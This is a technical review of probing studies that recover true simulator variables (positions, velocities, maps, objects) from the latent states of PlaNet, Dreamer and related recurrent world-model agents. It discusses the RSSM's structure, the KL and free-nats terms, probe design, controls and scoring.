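# Reading the simulator's true state from the latent states of PlaNet and Dreamer agents

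## The latent state, the simulator state and how a probe connects them

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes when an agent acts on it. World models come up mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The model lets the agent estimate the results of an action before taking it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models, which contain a dynamics function that a program can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, whose predictive regularities are part of a larger network with no separate dynamics function to call. PlaNet (the Deep Planning Network, first published in 2018) and the three versions of Dreamer that followed it are explicit world-model agents, and they can learn from camera images.

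Each PlaNet input image has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. The model compresses the image, together with what came before, into a latent state of 230 numbers, and the agent plans on latent states alone. At every step, PlaNet draws 1,000 candidate action sequences, each 12 steps long, runs the model forward on each, adds up the predicted rewards, and repeats the search ten times around the best candidates. Dreamer replaces the search with an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates future reward. Both networks train on latent sequences that the model generates. Neither agent has to generate images to act.

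So any information about the world that PlaNet uses when it plans must be in those 230 numbers. Checking this is much easier in a simulator than on a physical robot, because the simulator stores the exact value of every joint angle and velocity. A researcher can record the latents alongside the true values, freeze the world model, and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the true values from the latents. If the probe succeeds on new data, the latents contained the information in some form. Most of the difficulty lies in working out what that form is and in ruling out simpler reasons for the probe's success.

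### One step of the model

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the design that PlaNet and all three Dreamers share. The RSSM's latent state has two parts. The deterministic state $h_t$ is the activation vector of a recurrent network, and the stochastic state $z_t$ is a random draw from a distribution that the model computes. The PlaNet paper writes $s_t$ for the stochastic state, but this report uses $z_t$, as the later Dreamer papers do, and keeps $s_t$ for the simulator's state.

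1. The recurrent network updates the deterministic state from the previous latent and the previous action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. Another network turns $h_t$ into a distribution, the prior $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. This is a forecast of the stochastic state, and the current image plays no part in it.
3. The image $x_t$ arrives. A convolutional encoder combines it with $h_t$ into the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, and the model draws $z_t$ from that.
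4. The decoder reconstructs the image from both parts, $p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, and the reward head predicts the reward, $p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$.

When the agent imagines the future, it has no image, so it skips step 3 and uses a sample from the prior in place of $z_t$. This is called an open-loop rollout.

Hafner and colleagues combine a deterministic part with a stochastic one because, they argue, purely random transitions make it hard to carry information across many steps. A model could in theory learn to set the noise to zero for some coordinates, but training may never find that solution, and the deterministic path provides memory directly. They also trained agents with only one of the two parts. Both parts mattered on all six control tasks, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn.

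Importantly for probing, the image influences the rest of the model only through the sampled $z_t$. The encoder has no direct path into $h_t$, so anything $h_t$ holds about past images came through earlier samples.

### The training loss and free nats

At each time step, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

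The first term is the reconstruction error. PlaNet's decoder outputs a Gaussian with fixed variance, so this term amounts to the squared difference between predicted and true pixels. Leaving out an object of a few pixels therefore increases it only slightly. The second term is the corresponding error for the reward.

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It can be read as a penalty on surprise. If $h_t$ already predicted what the image shows, the posterior and prior coincide and the term is zero. For a single Gaussian coordinate where the two distributions have equal width and their means lie $d$ standard deviations apart, the term is $d^2/2$ nats, so a shift of two standard deviations gives 2 nats and a shift of four gives 8.

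The KL term is meant to train the prior to forecast better, but it also pushes the posterior towards whatever the prior can forecast. The encoder can achieve this by leaving out image content. To counter this, PlaNet uses free nats, replacing the KL term with $\max(3, \mathrm{KL})$, which is constant below 3 nats and so has no gradient there. New information from the image can therefore enter $z_t$ without penalty up to that level, about 4.3 bits per step.

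The Dreamer papers keep adjusting this KL term. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept PlaNet's RSSM for the first Dreamer and changed how the agent learns to act. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) dropped free nats for DreamerV2 and split the KL term into two copies, one that updates only the prior (weight 0.8) and one that updates only the posterior (weight 0.2). They introduced this "KL balancing" because the prior is poor early in training and they did not want to pull the representation towards it. DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) keeps the split and brings free nats back.

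| Agent | Type of $z_t$ | Size of $z_t$ | Size of $h_t$ | KL treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Gaussian | 30 dimensions | 200 units | unweighted, 3 free nats |
| DreamerV1 | Gaussian | as in PlaNet | as in PlaNet | weight β, free nats |
| DreamerV2 | categorical | 32 variables of 32 classes | 600 units | 0.8 prior, 0.2 posterior; no free nats |
| DreamerV3 | categorical | 16 to 96 classes per variable | 1,024 to 12,288 units | 1 prior, 0.1 posterior; 1 free nat each |

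The DreamerV3 ranges cover model sizes from 12 to 400 million parameters. The paper lists 1,024 recurrent units for the smallest model, but its rule of eight times the hidden size gives 2,048. The paper uses this model for the control tasks, so anyone who probes it should check the number of units in the code.

DreamerV2 replaced Gaussian latents with categorical ones, which changes the input to a probe. Its $z_t$ is a list of 1,024 zeros and ones with exactly 32 ones. A Gaussian latent could store a cart's position as one continuous number, whereas a categorical latent has to spread it over binary entries. Switching to categorical latents raised the agent's score on 42 of 55 Atari games and lowered it on 8. Hafner and colleagues offer several hypotheses for the improvement but say that they do not know the reason.

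### What the simulator stores

The simulator state $s_t$ is the set of variables from which the simulator computes its next step. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes the environment with two functions. $F$ computes the next state from the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$, and $g$ renders the state as an image, $x_t = g(s_t)$. An agent that learns from pixels receives only $x_t$, which can leave out much of $s_t$.

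In the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark of simulated bodies with motors, the state is small and consists mainly of joint positions and velocities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider count 3 numbers for a pendulum, 5 for a pole on a cart and 6 for a two-joint arm that reaches for a target. The first two counts fit a convention that writes an angle as its sine and cosine (two numbers for the pendulum's angle, one for its angular velocity). This convention also helps a probe, because a raw angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 in the middle of a smooth rotation, and a regression fits such a jump poorly.

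Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, stores the whole map, the player's position, the inventory, and internal counters such as the one that builds up until the food level drops by a point. The image shows only the player's surroundings and the inventory.

Minecraft has the same elements in three dimensions, with a new random world in every episode. Hafner and colleagues give DreamerV3 a 64 by 64 first-person image, along with inventory counts for over 400 items, the item in hand, and the levels of health, hunger and breath. A probe that finds the inventory in this agent's latent state has therefore only recovered one of the agent's inputs. Finding the player's coordinates would reveal more about what the agent has inferred, because they are not among the inputs.

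### Four kinds of variable

A low probe score for a variable is hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent ever had that information, so it helps to sort the simulator's variables by what the images reveal.

- Visible in the current image. The image $x_t$ alone fixes the value. The angle of a pole is an example, and so is the food level that Crafter draws on the screen.
- Visible earlier. Some past image showed the value and the present one does not. PlaNet's cartpole task has a fixed camera, and the cart can roll out of the frame. The model then has to remember where the cart was and update that from the actions.
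- Inferable only from motion. No single image fixes the value, but a sequence does. Velocities belong here. So do mass and friction when they leave no visible mark, since they only affect how things move.
- Never inferable. Nothing that the agent has received depends on the value. Examples are the unexplored part of a random map and the internal state of the random number generator.

A latent state can hold positions quite accurately and still give poor velocities, unless it averages over more than two frames. In the CartPole task that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use, one control step lasts 0.02 seconds. A velocity estimate from two successive images divides the change in position by 0.02 seconds, so an error of one millimetre in that change becomes an error of five centimetres per second.

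Which group a variable belongs to depends on the set-up as much as on the variable. An unexplored cave becomes visible when the player walks in. If every episode uses the same map, the model can store the layout in its weights during training and use it to infer a room that the agent has not yet entered in this episode. Random maps have regularities too (water tends to lie next to water), so a guess about unseen land can beat chance without any leak. A variable that can never be inferred is a useful check, because a probe that scores well on it reveals a mistake in the experiment.

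### Before the image and after it

By step 1 above, $h_t$ depends on the images up to $x_{t-1}$ and the actions up to $a_{t-1}$, but not on the image $x_t$. A probe from $h_t$ to the cart's position at time $t$ therefore tests whether the model predicted that position. The same probe on the posterior sample $z_t$ tests whether the encoder, which received $x_t$, encoded the position in the latent. The two scores measure different things, but they are easy to confuse because both vectors carry the index $t$.

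The difference may be slight when motion is smooth, since a cart moves little in 0.02 seconds, but it is large when something unexpected happens. Suppose a zombie walks into view in Crafter at time $t$. The state $z_t$ can contain this new information, but $h_t$ cannot, and the first deterministic state that can is $h_{t+1}$. A researcher who wants to know what the recurrent network stores, rather than what it predicts, should pair $h_{t+1}$ with the simulator state at time $t$.

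The decoder receives both $h_t$ and $z_t$, so $z_t$ doesn't need to repeat what $h_t$ already supplies. Hafner and colleagues describe the KL term as encouraging the model to reuse information from past steps. A slow-moving quantity could therefore be almost absent from $z_t$ but well represented in the full latent state. To test whether the model represents a variable at all, the probe should take both vectors joined together. Separate scores for $h_t$ and $z_t$ then help locate the variable, but they need to be compared with care because the vectors differ in width. PlaNet's $h_t$ has 200 coordinates and its $z_t$ has 30, so a regression on $h_t$ has more inputs to predict from.

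### Linear probes and MLP probes

Write $u_t$ for the frozen vector under test ($h_t$, $z_t$ or both) and $y_t$ for the simulator variable. A linear probe predicts

$$\hat{y}_t = W u_t + b$$

and ridge regression, the usual way to fit it, chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert y_t - W u_t - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, which matters when the latent has thousands of correlated coordinates and the data come from few episodes. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, which is close to no penalty.

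An MLP probe (multilayer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer in between. With one hidden layer and a nonlinear function $\sigma$,

$$\hat{y}_t = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 u_t + b_1) + b_2$$

Probes have no standard size. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) uses a probe with one hidden layer of 128 units, fitted on about 1.2 million pairs of latent and simulator states, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units.

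A linear probe succeeds only if the variable varies along a fixed direction in the latent space, while an MLP probe succeeds if a modest further computation can recover it. In an artificial test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider pass the true CartPole state through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. Linear decoding is poor from the outset, but nonlinear decoding stays at a perfect score. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the variable is absent. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring* takes a good linear score as a sign of a more linear representation, and a gain that appears only with the MLP as a sign of an entangled one.

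That reading is sensible, but a good MLP score may be due to computation in the MLP itself. A large enough network can also extract a pole's angle from raw pixels, which determine the angle but don't contain a model of the pole.

### Scores and controls

The most common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the variable. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, and on new data the score can fall below 0. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of $|y_t - \hat{y}_t|$ in physical units such as metres or radians. For yes-or-no variables and map tiles, the share of correct answers takes their place.

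$R^2$ depends on how much the variable moves in the test data. Suppose a probe's typical error on cart position is 5 centimetres. If the cart ranges widely, with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, $R^2$ is 0.99. If a skilled controller holds the cart nearly still, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the same error gives an $R^2$ of 0. MAE would be the same in both cases. This is a reason to report both metrics and to collect the test data with a controller that visits many states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider collect such data with 1,000 episodes of random but smoothly varying actions.

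Neither number means much without a baseline. The simplest baseline always predicts the mean or, for map tiles, the most common tile. If 70 per cent of a map is grass, a probe with 70 per cent accuracy may have learned only to predict grass every time.

A no-memory baseline is more demanding. It trains the same kind of probe on features of the current image alone, which shows how much of the score needs no history. For a variable visible in the current image, this baseline may match the probe on the full latent, in which case the result is not evidence of memory. For a velocity or the position of a cart outside the frame, the gap between the two probes indicates how much memory helps. If the baseline's image features are poor, the gap will overstate that benefit.

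Probing an untrained network with the same architecture checks whether training contributed anything. This control is useful because a recurrent network with random weights still mixes its past inputs into its activations, and a flexible probe can recover some of them. *RigidBench* (2026) runs it on Wan, a video generator, by applying the same linear and MLP probes to a randomly initialised copy of the network. The benefit of training is clearest with the linear probe, as one would expect, because an MLP can make up for badly arranged features.

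The researcher shuffles the targets so that the latents are no longer paired with their true values, then trains the probe again. The probe can then learn only the variable's general distribution, so its error gives a floor for performance. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divide the real probe's MAE by the shuffled probe's, which also puts errors in radians and metres per second on a common scale. A ratio of 5 per cent means the real probe's error is one twentieth that of a probe with no usable input.

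The last precaution is to assign whole episodes, rather than single frames, to the training or test set. Successive frames of an episode are nearly identical, so a random split of single frames leaves almost every test frame with a near-copy in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorisation. The problem is worse in Crafter or Minecraft, because each episode has its own map. A probe could identify the episode and reproduce its memorised map, including parts that the agent has never visited. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider put 80 per cent of episodes in the training set and the rest in the test set, and *RigidBench* splits by video.

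### Samples and probabilities

For the same model, a probe's score can also depend on whether the probe is given $z_t$, which is a sample from the posterior, or the posterior's parameters. These parameters are the class probabilities in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, and the mean and standard deviation in PlaNet and DreamerV1.

A toy case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the encoder represents it as the probability $p$ that a two-class variable comes out as 1. A probe on the probability recovers the position exactly, with an $R^2$ of 1. A probe on a single draw receives only a 0 or a 1, so its best guesses are 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, and its $R^2$ is 1/3. More variables or averaging over repeated draws would help. DreamerV3 adds some noise by mixing 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into every categorical. With 32 variables, as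 in DreamerV2, about a quarter of all steps would contain at least one draw from the uniform part.

Whether to probe the probabilities or the sample depends on the question. A probe on the probabilities measures what the encoder extracted from the image, while a probe on the sample measures what the rest of the agent received at that step, since the decoder, the reward head and the recurrent network all take the sample as input. DreamerV2's training code lets gradients flow through the probabilities, but it still passes the sample forward. Readers can't compare a paper's score for "the latent" with other results unless the paper says which of the two it used.

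## 2018 to 2019: PlaNet reads positions and velocities from its latents

Hafner and colleagues, who invented the RSSM, were also the first to probe one. In an appendix to the PlaNet paper, they froze a trained agent's dynamics model and fitted small neural networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and reward open-loop, without new images. They concluded that the latent space holds most of the information about the underlying system, and that the model can predict this information accurately beyond PlaNet's 12-step planning horizon.

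PlaNet repeats each action eight times on the cartpole task and twice on the walker task, so its 12-step plans span 96 simulator steps on cartpole and 24 on walker.

The result is one figure with a short caption, and Hafner and colleagues do not name the environment in it. Their released code lists simulator variables for each task. For cartpole, cheetah (a running body) and cup (catching a ball), the list is exactly reward, position and velocity. The finger task adds touch, the reacher adds the direction to its target, and the walker has height and orientations instead of position. If the figure shows everything on a task's list, it comes from cartpole, cheetah or cup.

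The open-loop design makes the test stronger than an ordinary readout. Finding a pole's angle in a latent just after an image has arrived is weak evidence about the model, since the image shows the angle. After ten steps without images, the prediction can depend only on the starting latent and the actions. Forecasting a moving body's position also requires some estimate of its speed, so a good position forecast is indirect evidence that the latent contains velocity. In the same paper, Hafner and colleagues gave the RSSM five frames of the cheetah and let it continue without further images, and the decoded images stayed pixel-accurate for 50 steps. This is also indirect evidence of velocity, since the images would probably have drifted if the model had the speeds badly wrong.

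Still, the figure doesn't fully support its caption. It shows curves but no table of errors, so readers can't put a number on "accurately" or compare positions with velocities on a common scale. That comparison matters because probes in 2026 had larger errors for velocities than for positions. The reward curve adds little, since the training loss already pushes the latent to predict reward. The probes behind the figure were all neural networks, so the result doesn't show whether any variable lies along a fixed direction in the latent space.

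Hafner and colleagues also report no controls, neither an untrained RSSM nor an image-only baseline. For an open-loop test, that baseline would be a network that forecasts the positions from the last real image and the actions that follow. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a single frame and the actions were enough for some of the forecast.

There are no separate scores for $h_t$ and $z_t$. If the diagnostic networks received both parts joined, as the decoder does, the figure shows only what they could read from the whole latent.

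### Removing one part of the latent

The PlaNet paper comes closest to testing the two parts separately in the comparison, mentioned earlier, of agents that have only one of them. One version was purely stochastic, and another was purely deterministic, built on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the type of recurrent network that computes $h_t$ in PlaNet. Hafner and colleagues trained each with five random seeds on the six control tasks, and the deterministic one failed to learn.

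"Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels" attributes the model's memory to the deterministic part of the latent state and offers two explanations for the importance of the stochastic part, $z_t$. The agent cannot fully observe how an episode starts, so the future is uncertain to the agent, and a deterministic model can represent only one future. Alternatively, the noise may add a safety margin to planning. A search through thousands of action sequences tends to find those for which the model wrongly predicts a high reward, and noise makes such errors harder to exploit. If the second explanation is right, $z_t$ could be essential to the agent's score without containing any particular simulator variable.

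The published settings for the deterministic version raise a further doubt. In their instructions for reproducing the experiments, Hafner and colleagues replace each sample of $z_t$ with its mean and set the weight of the KL term to zero. Images still enter through the same coordinates. But in PlaNet's loss, the KL term is the only one that trains the prior, and the planner uses the prior at every imagined step. With a weight of zero, the planner would be relying on an untrained network, unless another part of the code trains it. If the runs in the paper used these settings, part of the failure may have nothing to do with missing uncertainty. (The instructions also warn that the agent has changed since the paper, so the original runs may have differed.)

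The stochastic version lacks the 200 GRU units, so if $z_t$ keeps its size, the latent shrinks from 230 numbers to 30. A lower score could then reflect the smaller latent as well as the loss of memory.

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would not locate a variable. Take the cart that can roll out of the fixed camera's view. Hafner and colleagues say that the swing-up task requires the agent to memorise the cart when this happens. PlaNet scores 821 on it, and the same search algorithm with the true simulator scores 850, so the learned model costs the agent little. That result is compatible with several very different latents:

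- $h_t$ holds the cart's position and updates it from the actions.
- Each sample of $z_t$ passes the position on to the next step, and $h_t$ holds only part of it.
- The latent holds something cruder, such as which way to push to bring the cart back.
- The agent keeps the cart in the frame, so the problem rarely comes up.

A probe could separate these cases. The researcher would try to read the cart's position from $h_t$, from $z_t$ and from both together, using only the steps at which the cart is out of view. An image-only baseline should do poorly on these steps, although an empty track does reveal that the cart is somewhere beyond the edge. In the last case, the data would contain few such steps. If PlaNet's figure does come from cartpole, it comes close to this test, because an open-loop rollout hides the cart completely. But the rollout also hides the pole and the empty track, and because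 position was read from both parts of the latent together, the figure doesn't show which part kept it.

Latents with different contents can also produce similar scores. PlaNet scores 662 on the cheetah task, slightly above the 656 of the planner with the true simulator, so anything missing from PlaNet's latent made no difference there. But that planner only compares rewards over the next 12 steps, so a latent could lack a variable that doesn't affect reward in that window without lowering the score.

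### Probing recurrent agents for places and objects

Other DeepMind researchers were probing recurrent networks for hidden state at about the same time. They did not use the RSSM, but they published more numbers and tested variables that are harder to see than a joint angle. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) asked in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* whether a recurrent network trained on first-person images forms a belief state, a summary of the past that captures which states of the world are still possible.

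Their network was a GRU with 512 units. It received the current image as well as the past, so its activations correspond to PlaNet's full latent after the image arrives, not to $h_t$ alone. They compared two training objectives, generating the next frame and contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains the network to distinguish the true future image from a randomly chosen one. One version of CPC also received the actions between the current image and the future one. The data came from an agent acting at random in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. An MLP probe with two hidden layers of 512 units then predicted the agent's grid cell and its direction (one of four), without passing gradients back into the GRU.

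In the four main environments, Guo and colleagues also gave the probe the agent's starting position and direction. A good score there means the network tracked the agent's movement since the start, which is easier than working out its location from images alone.

The table gives probe losses (lower is better). The position and object columns use different losses, so they are not comparable with each other.

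| Training objective | Position, simple room | Position, hilly terrain | Objects, no teleport | Objects, teleport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next frame | 0.118 | 1.831 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| CPC, up to 30 steps ahead | 0.562 | 2.280 | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| CPC with actions, 1 step ahead | 0.689 | 3.348 | not reported | not reported |
| CPC with actions, up to 30 steps ahead | 0.240 | 1.589 | 0.164 | 0.086 |

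The terrain has 100 cells and four directions, so a uniform guess over all 400 combinations would have a loss of $\ln 400$, or about 6.0. The best result, 1.589, is equivalent to a uniform guess among about five combinations. Predicting only one step ahead with the same method gives a loss equivalent to a uniform guess among about 28.

Object positions were much harder to recover. In a room and a maze where they changed every episode, the probe failed to recover them whichever method was used to train the network. The probe did well in the simple room, but the objects there never moved, and Guo and colleagues think it just memorised where they were. The terrain came from a fixed set of maps, and they suspect that the network encodes the current map and the probe supplies the object positions for that map. The network may therefore not represent object positions in either environment, even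 though the probe scored well.

Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects had too little effect on future images, and tested this with two small rooms. In one, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, and in the other the objects did nothing. Teleporting lowered the object loss for all three methods, by almost half for CPC with actions. It also led the network to retain the objects' positions after the agent had turned away, whereas without it the probe could find objects only while they were in view. Some of the gain may come from better data, because teleporting changes where the agent spends its time and repeatedly gives it a view of the room from a known spot. I still find the main explanation plausible, because the effect appears with quite different training objectives.

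These probes could also represent uncertainty, because they output a probability for every cell. Guo and colleagues built two parallel hallways that look the same until the agent nears the exit, and did not give the probe the agent's starting position. At first the probe assigned probability to both hallways, then shifted it to the correct one as soon as the agent could see out. A probe trained on squared error would predict a point between the two hallways, where the agent never is. Its low $R^2$ would suggest that the network lacked information, even though the network had represented the ambiguity correctly.

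### Reading a map from SimCore

*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) decoded whole maps rather than single positions. The agent has a recurrent network that takes in images, and a second one, SimCore, that starts from the first network's state and runs forward using only actions. An image generator then predicts the frame that the agent will receive several steps later. The maximum number of steps ahead is called the overshoot length.

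In theory, predicting one step ahead should be enough. If $b_t$ is the network's state, the probability of a whole future factorises as

$$p(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \ldots \mid b_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid b_t)\, p(x_{t+2} \mid b_{t+1}) \cdots$$

so a network that predicts every next frame perfectly must hold everything relevant to the future. In practice, Gregor and colleagues argue, the last few frames nearly determine the next one. The network gains almost nothing by storing a building that it passed a minute ago, and training gives it little reason to do so. Predicting a frame further ahead makes the building useful.

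They tested this in Random City, where each episode places coloured boxes at random on a plane. A scripted agent walked between random locations, without reinforcement learning. They trained one-layer MLPs to read the agent's position and direction from the frozen state, and a convolutional network to draw a map of the city from above. Neither affected the training of the state. Boxes appeared on the map as the agent saw them and stayed there after they left its view.

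Longer overshoots improved the decoding of both position and map, up to a point, for every training objective. States trained with a contrastive objective gave the most accurate positions but poor maps, while states trained with an image generator gave the best maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the contrastive objective does not require a map because an accurate location is enough to tell moments within an episode apart, and episodes in a varied city are easy to tell apart without a map.

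The map's mean squared error was about 160 for the contrastive model with an overshoot of 1, and about 117 for the generator with an overshoot of 12 and a Kanerva memory (a compact external store that merges new information into old). This drop of about a quarter is the paper's clearest numerical contrast, but the two models differ in three ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of overshooting.

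Gregor and colleagues also trained agents by reinforcement learning in DeepMind Lab, where longer overshoots improved the agents' maps but not their task performance. They note that permanent landmarks on the horizon may have let the agent reach its goal without a map. For PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues tried a related method, latent overshooting, which trains multi-step forecasts against later posteriors without generating images. It slightly lowered the RSSM's task scores, so they left it out of the final agent. They give no probe results for the two versions, so the latents may have differed in ways that the scores don't measure.

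A poor probe result doesn't prove that the information is missing. One memory system in the SimCore experiments stores a vector from every past step, so it probably still holds the information needed for the map, but its maps were worse than those from the Kanerva memory. Gregor and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting the information and acknowledge that their readout method may be at fault. In a larger natural landscape, where an LSTM agent (another type of recurrent network) learned to collect blocks, the probe recovered an approximate map, but places faded from it the longer they stayed out of view. The Memory Maze benchmark later tested this kind of memory more systematically.

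## 2019 to 2022: what reconstruction puts in the latent and what stays in the decoder

A latent state is most likely to hold a variable if storing it helped lower the training loss. In PlaNet and the Dreamer agents, most of the training signal for what to store comes from the decoder, because the reconstruction loss covers 12,288 pixel values per step while the reward loss covers one number. Hafner and colleagues include a decoder in PlaNet for its rich training signal, not for planning, so the agent can't use anything stored only in the decoder's weights when it acts.

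The decoder can turn 230 numbers into a full image because most of the image is the same in every frame. The texture of the floor, the camera angle and the lengths of a robot's limbs don't change during a Control Suite task. Training can store them in the decoder's weights, so the latent needs to carry only what varies. A decoded picture of the cheetah can have legs of the right length even if the latent contains nothing about leg length. A probe couldn't test for leg length in this data, because a constant has no variance to explain and its $R^2$ is undefined. The decoder can also fill in details that vary but follow from other information in the latent, such as a shadow that moves with the body.

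The current image has to supply only what $h_t$ lacks. In the appendix to the DreamerV1 paper, Hafner and colleagues derive the training loss from an objective that makes this explicit:

$$\max\; I(\text{latents};\ \text{images, rewards} \mid \text{actions}) \;-\; \beta\, I(\text{latents};\ \text{dataset index} \mid \text{actions})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information, in nats, that one quantity contains about another. The first term favours latents that predict the images and rewards. The second penalises information extracted from the particular recording, which the dataset index identifies. The sum of the KL terms over an episode is an upper bound on this information. The penalty for reconstructing an image is therefore smallest when the model relies on earlier steps as far as possible.

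The decoder is in effect a nonlinear probe that predicts pixels, but it differs from an ordinary probe in two ways. Its gradient reaches the world model, so the latent adapts to the decoder during training. Its loss also weights each variable by how many pixels it changes, regardless of its importance for the physics or the reward.

### When a small object is worth encoding

We can use PlaNet's loss to estimate roughly when the latent encodes a small object. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements from a trained agent.

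The fixed variance in PlaNet's pixel loss is 1, so an error of $e$ in one value costs $e^2/2$ nats. Suppose that pixel values span a range of 1, and that a white object of 2 by 2 pixels is equally likely to appear anywhere on a black background. If the latent omits the object, the decoder draws only background and is wrong by 1 in each of $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ values:

$$12 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 6 \text{ nats}$$

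The alternative is to encode the position. The image has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ positions, and if $h_t$ gives no hint of the right one, the KL cost of naming it is

$$\ln 4{,}096 \approx 8.3 \text{ nats}$$

Leaving the object out lowers the loss by 2.3 nats per step, so a perfectly optimised model would omit it unless the reward depended on it. Encoding a rough position, to within a block of 16 positions, takes 5.5 nats but lowers the reconstruction error by only about 1.1, because the decoder can at best draw a faint smudge over the block.

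Predictable motion reverses the result. If the object moves by at most one pixel in each direction per step, then once the model has located it, encoding its next position means specifying one of nine possibilities, which takes $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats. Encoding loses 2.3 nats on the first frame and gains 3.8 on every later one, so the net gain is positive by the second frame. If the past fixes the motion completely, encoding the later positions requires no further nats. A rolling object can therefore be worth encoding even when an object of the same size and colour that jumps at random is not.

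PlaNet allows 3 free nats per step, and DreamerV1 keeps this allowance on the control tasks, so whether a small object is worth encoding can also depend on what else is moving. If nothing else in the image is new, encoding the object's random position adds only 5.3 nats to the loss, less than the 6 nats added by omitting it. But if a moving robot already uses up the 3 free nats, encoding the position adds the full 8.3.

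The later Dreamers penalize the encoder less for putting image content in the latent. In DreamerV3, the copy of the KL term that trains the encoder has a weight of 0.1, so encoding the same position adds about 0.8 nats to the encoder's loss. Hafner and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a different KL weight for each kind of environment, as earlier world models required. They explain that 3D scenes full of irrelevant detail need a strong penalty, while games with static backgrounds need a weak one because single pixels may matter. They report that a small weight combined with free nats works for both.

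DreamerV2 matches or beats the model-free agents on most Atari games but not on Video Pinball, possibly because its latent state omits the ball. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction loss does too little to make the model represent the ball, which is the most important object in the game but occupies a single pixel. The images are greyscale, so leaving out a ball at full contrast adds only 0.5 nats to the reconstruction loss. However, the KL term has an overall weight of 0.1 on Atari and only a fifth of that reaches the encoder, so the encoder's penalty for a new position is about 0.17 nats. By this estimate, omitting the ball is favoured only if its contrast is below about 58 per cent. The hypothesis may still be right for a brighter ball, since training may not find the optimum when the gradient is so small. Probing the latent state for the ball's position would test this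 directly.

### What a reconstruction says about the state

Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, call this kind of failure "object vanishing". Dreamer's reconstructions of five tasks, three from the Control Suite and two of their own that resemble industrial work, fail to show small or thin objects that matter for the task in their correct positions. They argue that errors on such objects are insignificant next to errors on the textures that fill most of the image, so the encoder gets only a weak signal to represent the objects.

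Okada and Taniguchi replaced the decoder with a contrastive objective inspired by CPC. Their agent outscored Dreamer and several model-free agents on the five tasks. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because they also added a linear dynamics model and randomly cropped the training images, and they call both changes indispensable.

They treat a missing object in the reconstruction as evidence that the latent lacks it. This is a reasonable first guess, but the reconstruction can miss an object even when the latent encodes its position well. If the latent narrows the white object's position to a 4 by 4 block, the decoder draws the average over the 16 possible positions, because it minimises squared error. Even the brightest pixel then has only a quarter of the object's contrast, and a person looking at the picture would barely see the object. Yet a position probe would have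 a typical error of about one pixel on each axis and an $R^2$ of 0.996. The reward loss could produce such a latent. In the reacher task, for example, the reward depends on where the target is, however few pixels the target covers.

A latent with the wrong state can also produce a good image. The decoder has to reconstruct only the current frame, which doesn't show velocity, so a latent with no information about speed can still yield a perfect image. (Velocity may enter the latent anyway, because it makes the next posterior easier to predict and so lowers the KL term.) The latent can also lack information about an object hidden behind another one without affecting the image. Even when an object is visible, an image that looks right shows its position only to the nearest pixel, which covers more than six centimetres if the image spans four metres of track.

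The decoder can draw constant features of a scene from its weights alone, such as a table that stands in the same place throughout training. If a researcher moved the table in the simulator and the decoder still drew it in the old place, the earlier accurate pictures would have been no evidence that the latent encoded where the table was.

### Removing the image gradient or the reward gradient

Experiments that change the training signal offer another way to find out what reconstruction contributes. For DreamerV1, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model in three ways, with five random seeds each:

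- with image reconstruction and reward prediction, the standard version;
- with a contrastive objective in place of reconstruction, plus reward prediction;
- with reward prediction alone.

Reconstruction did best on most tasks. The contrastive version solved about half of them, and reward prediction alone was not enough. The paper shows these comparisons as learning curves, without a table of final scores for the variants. The standard version averaged 823 out of a possible 1,000 across the 20 control tasks.

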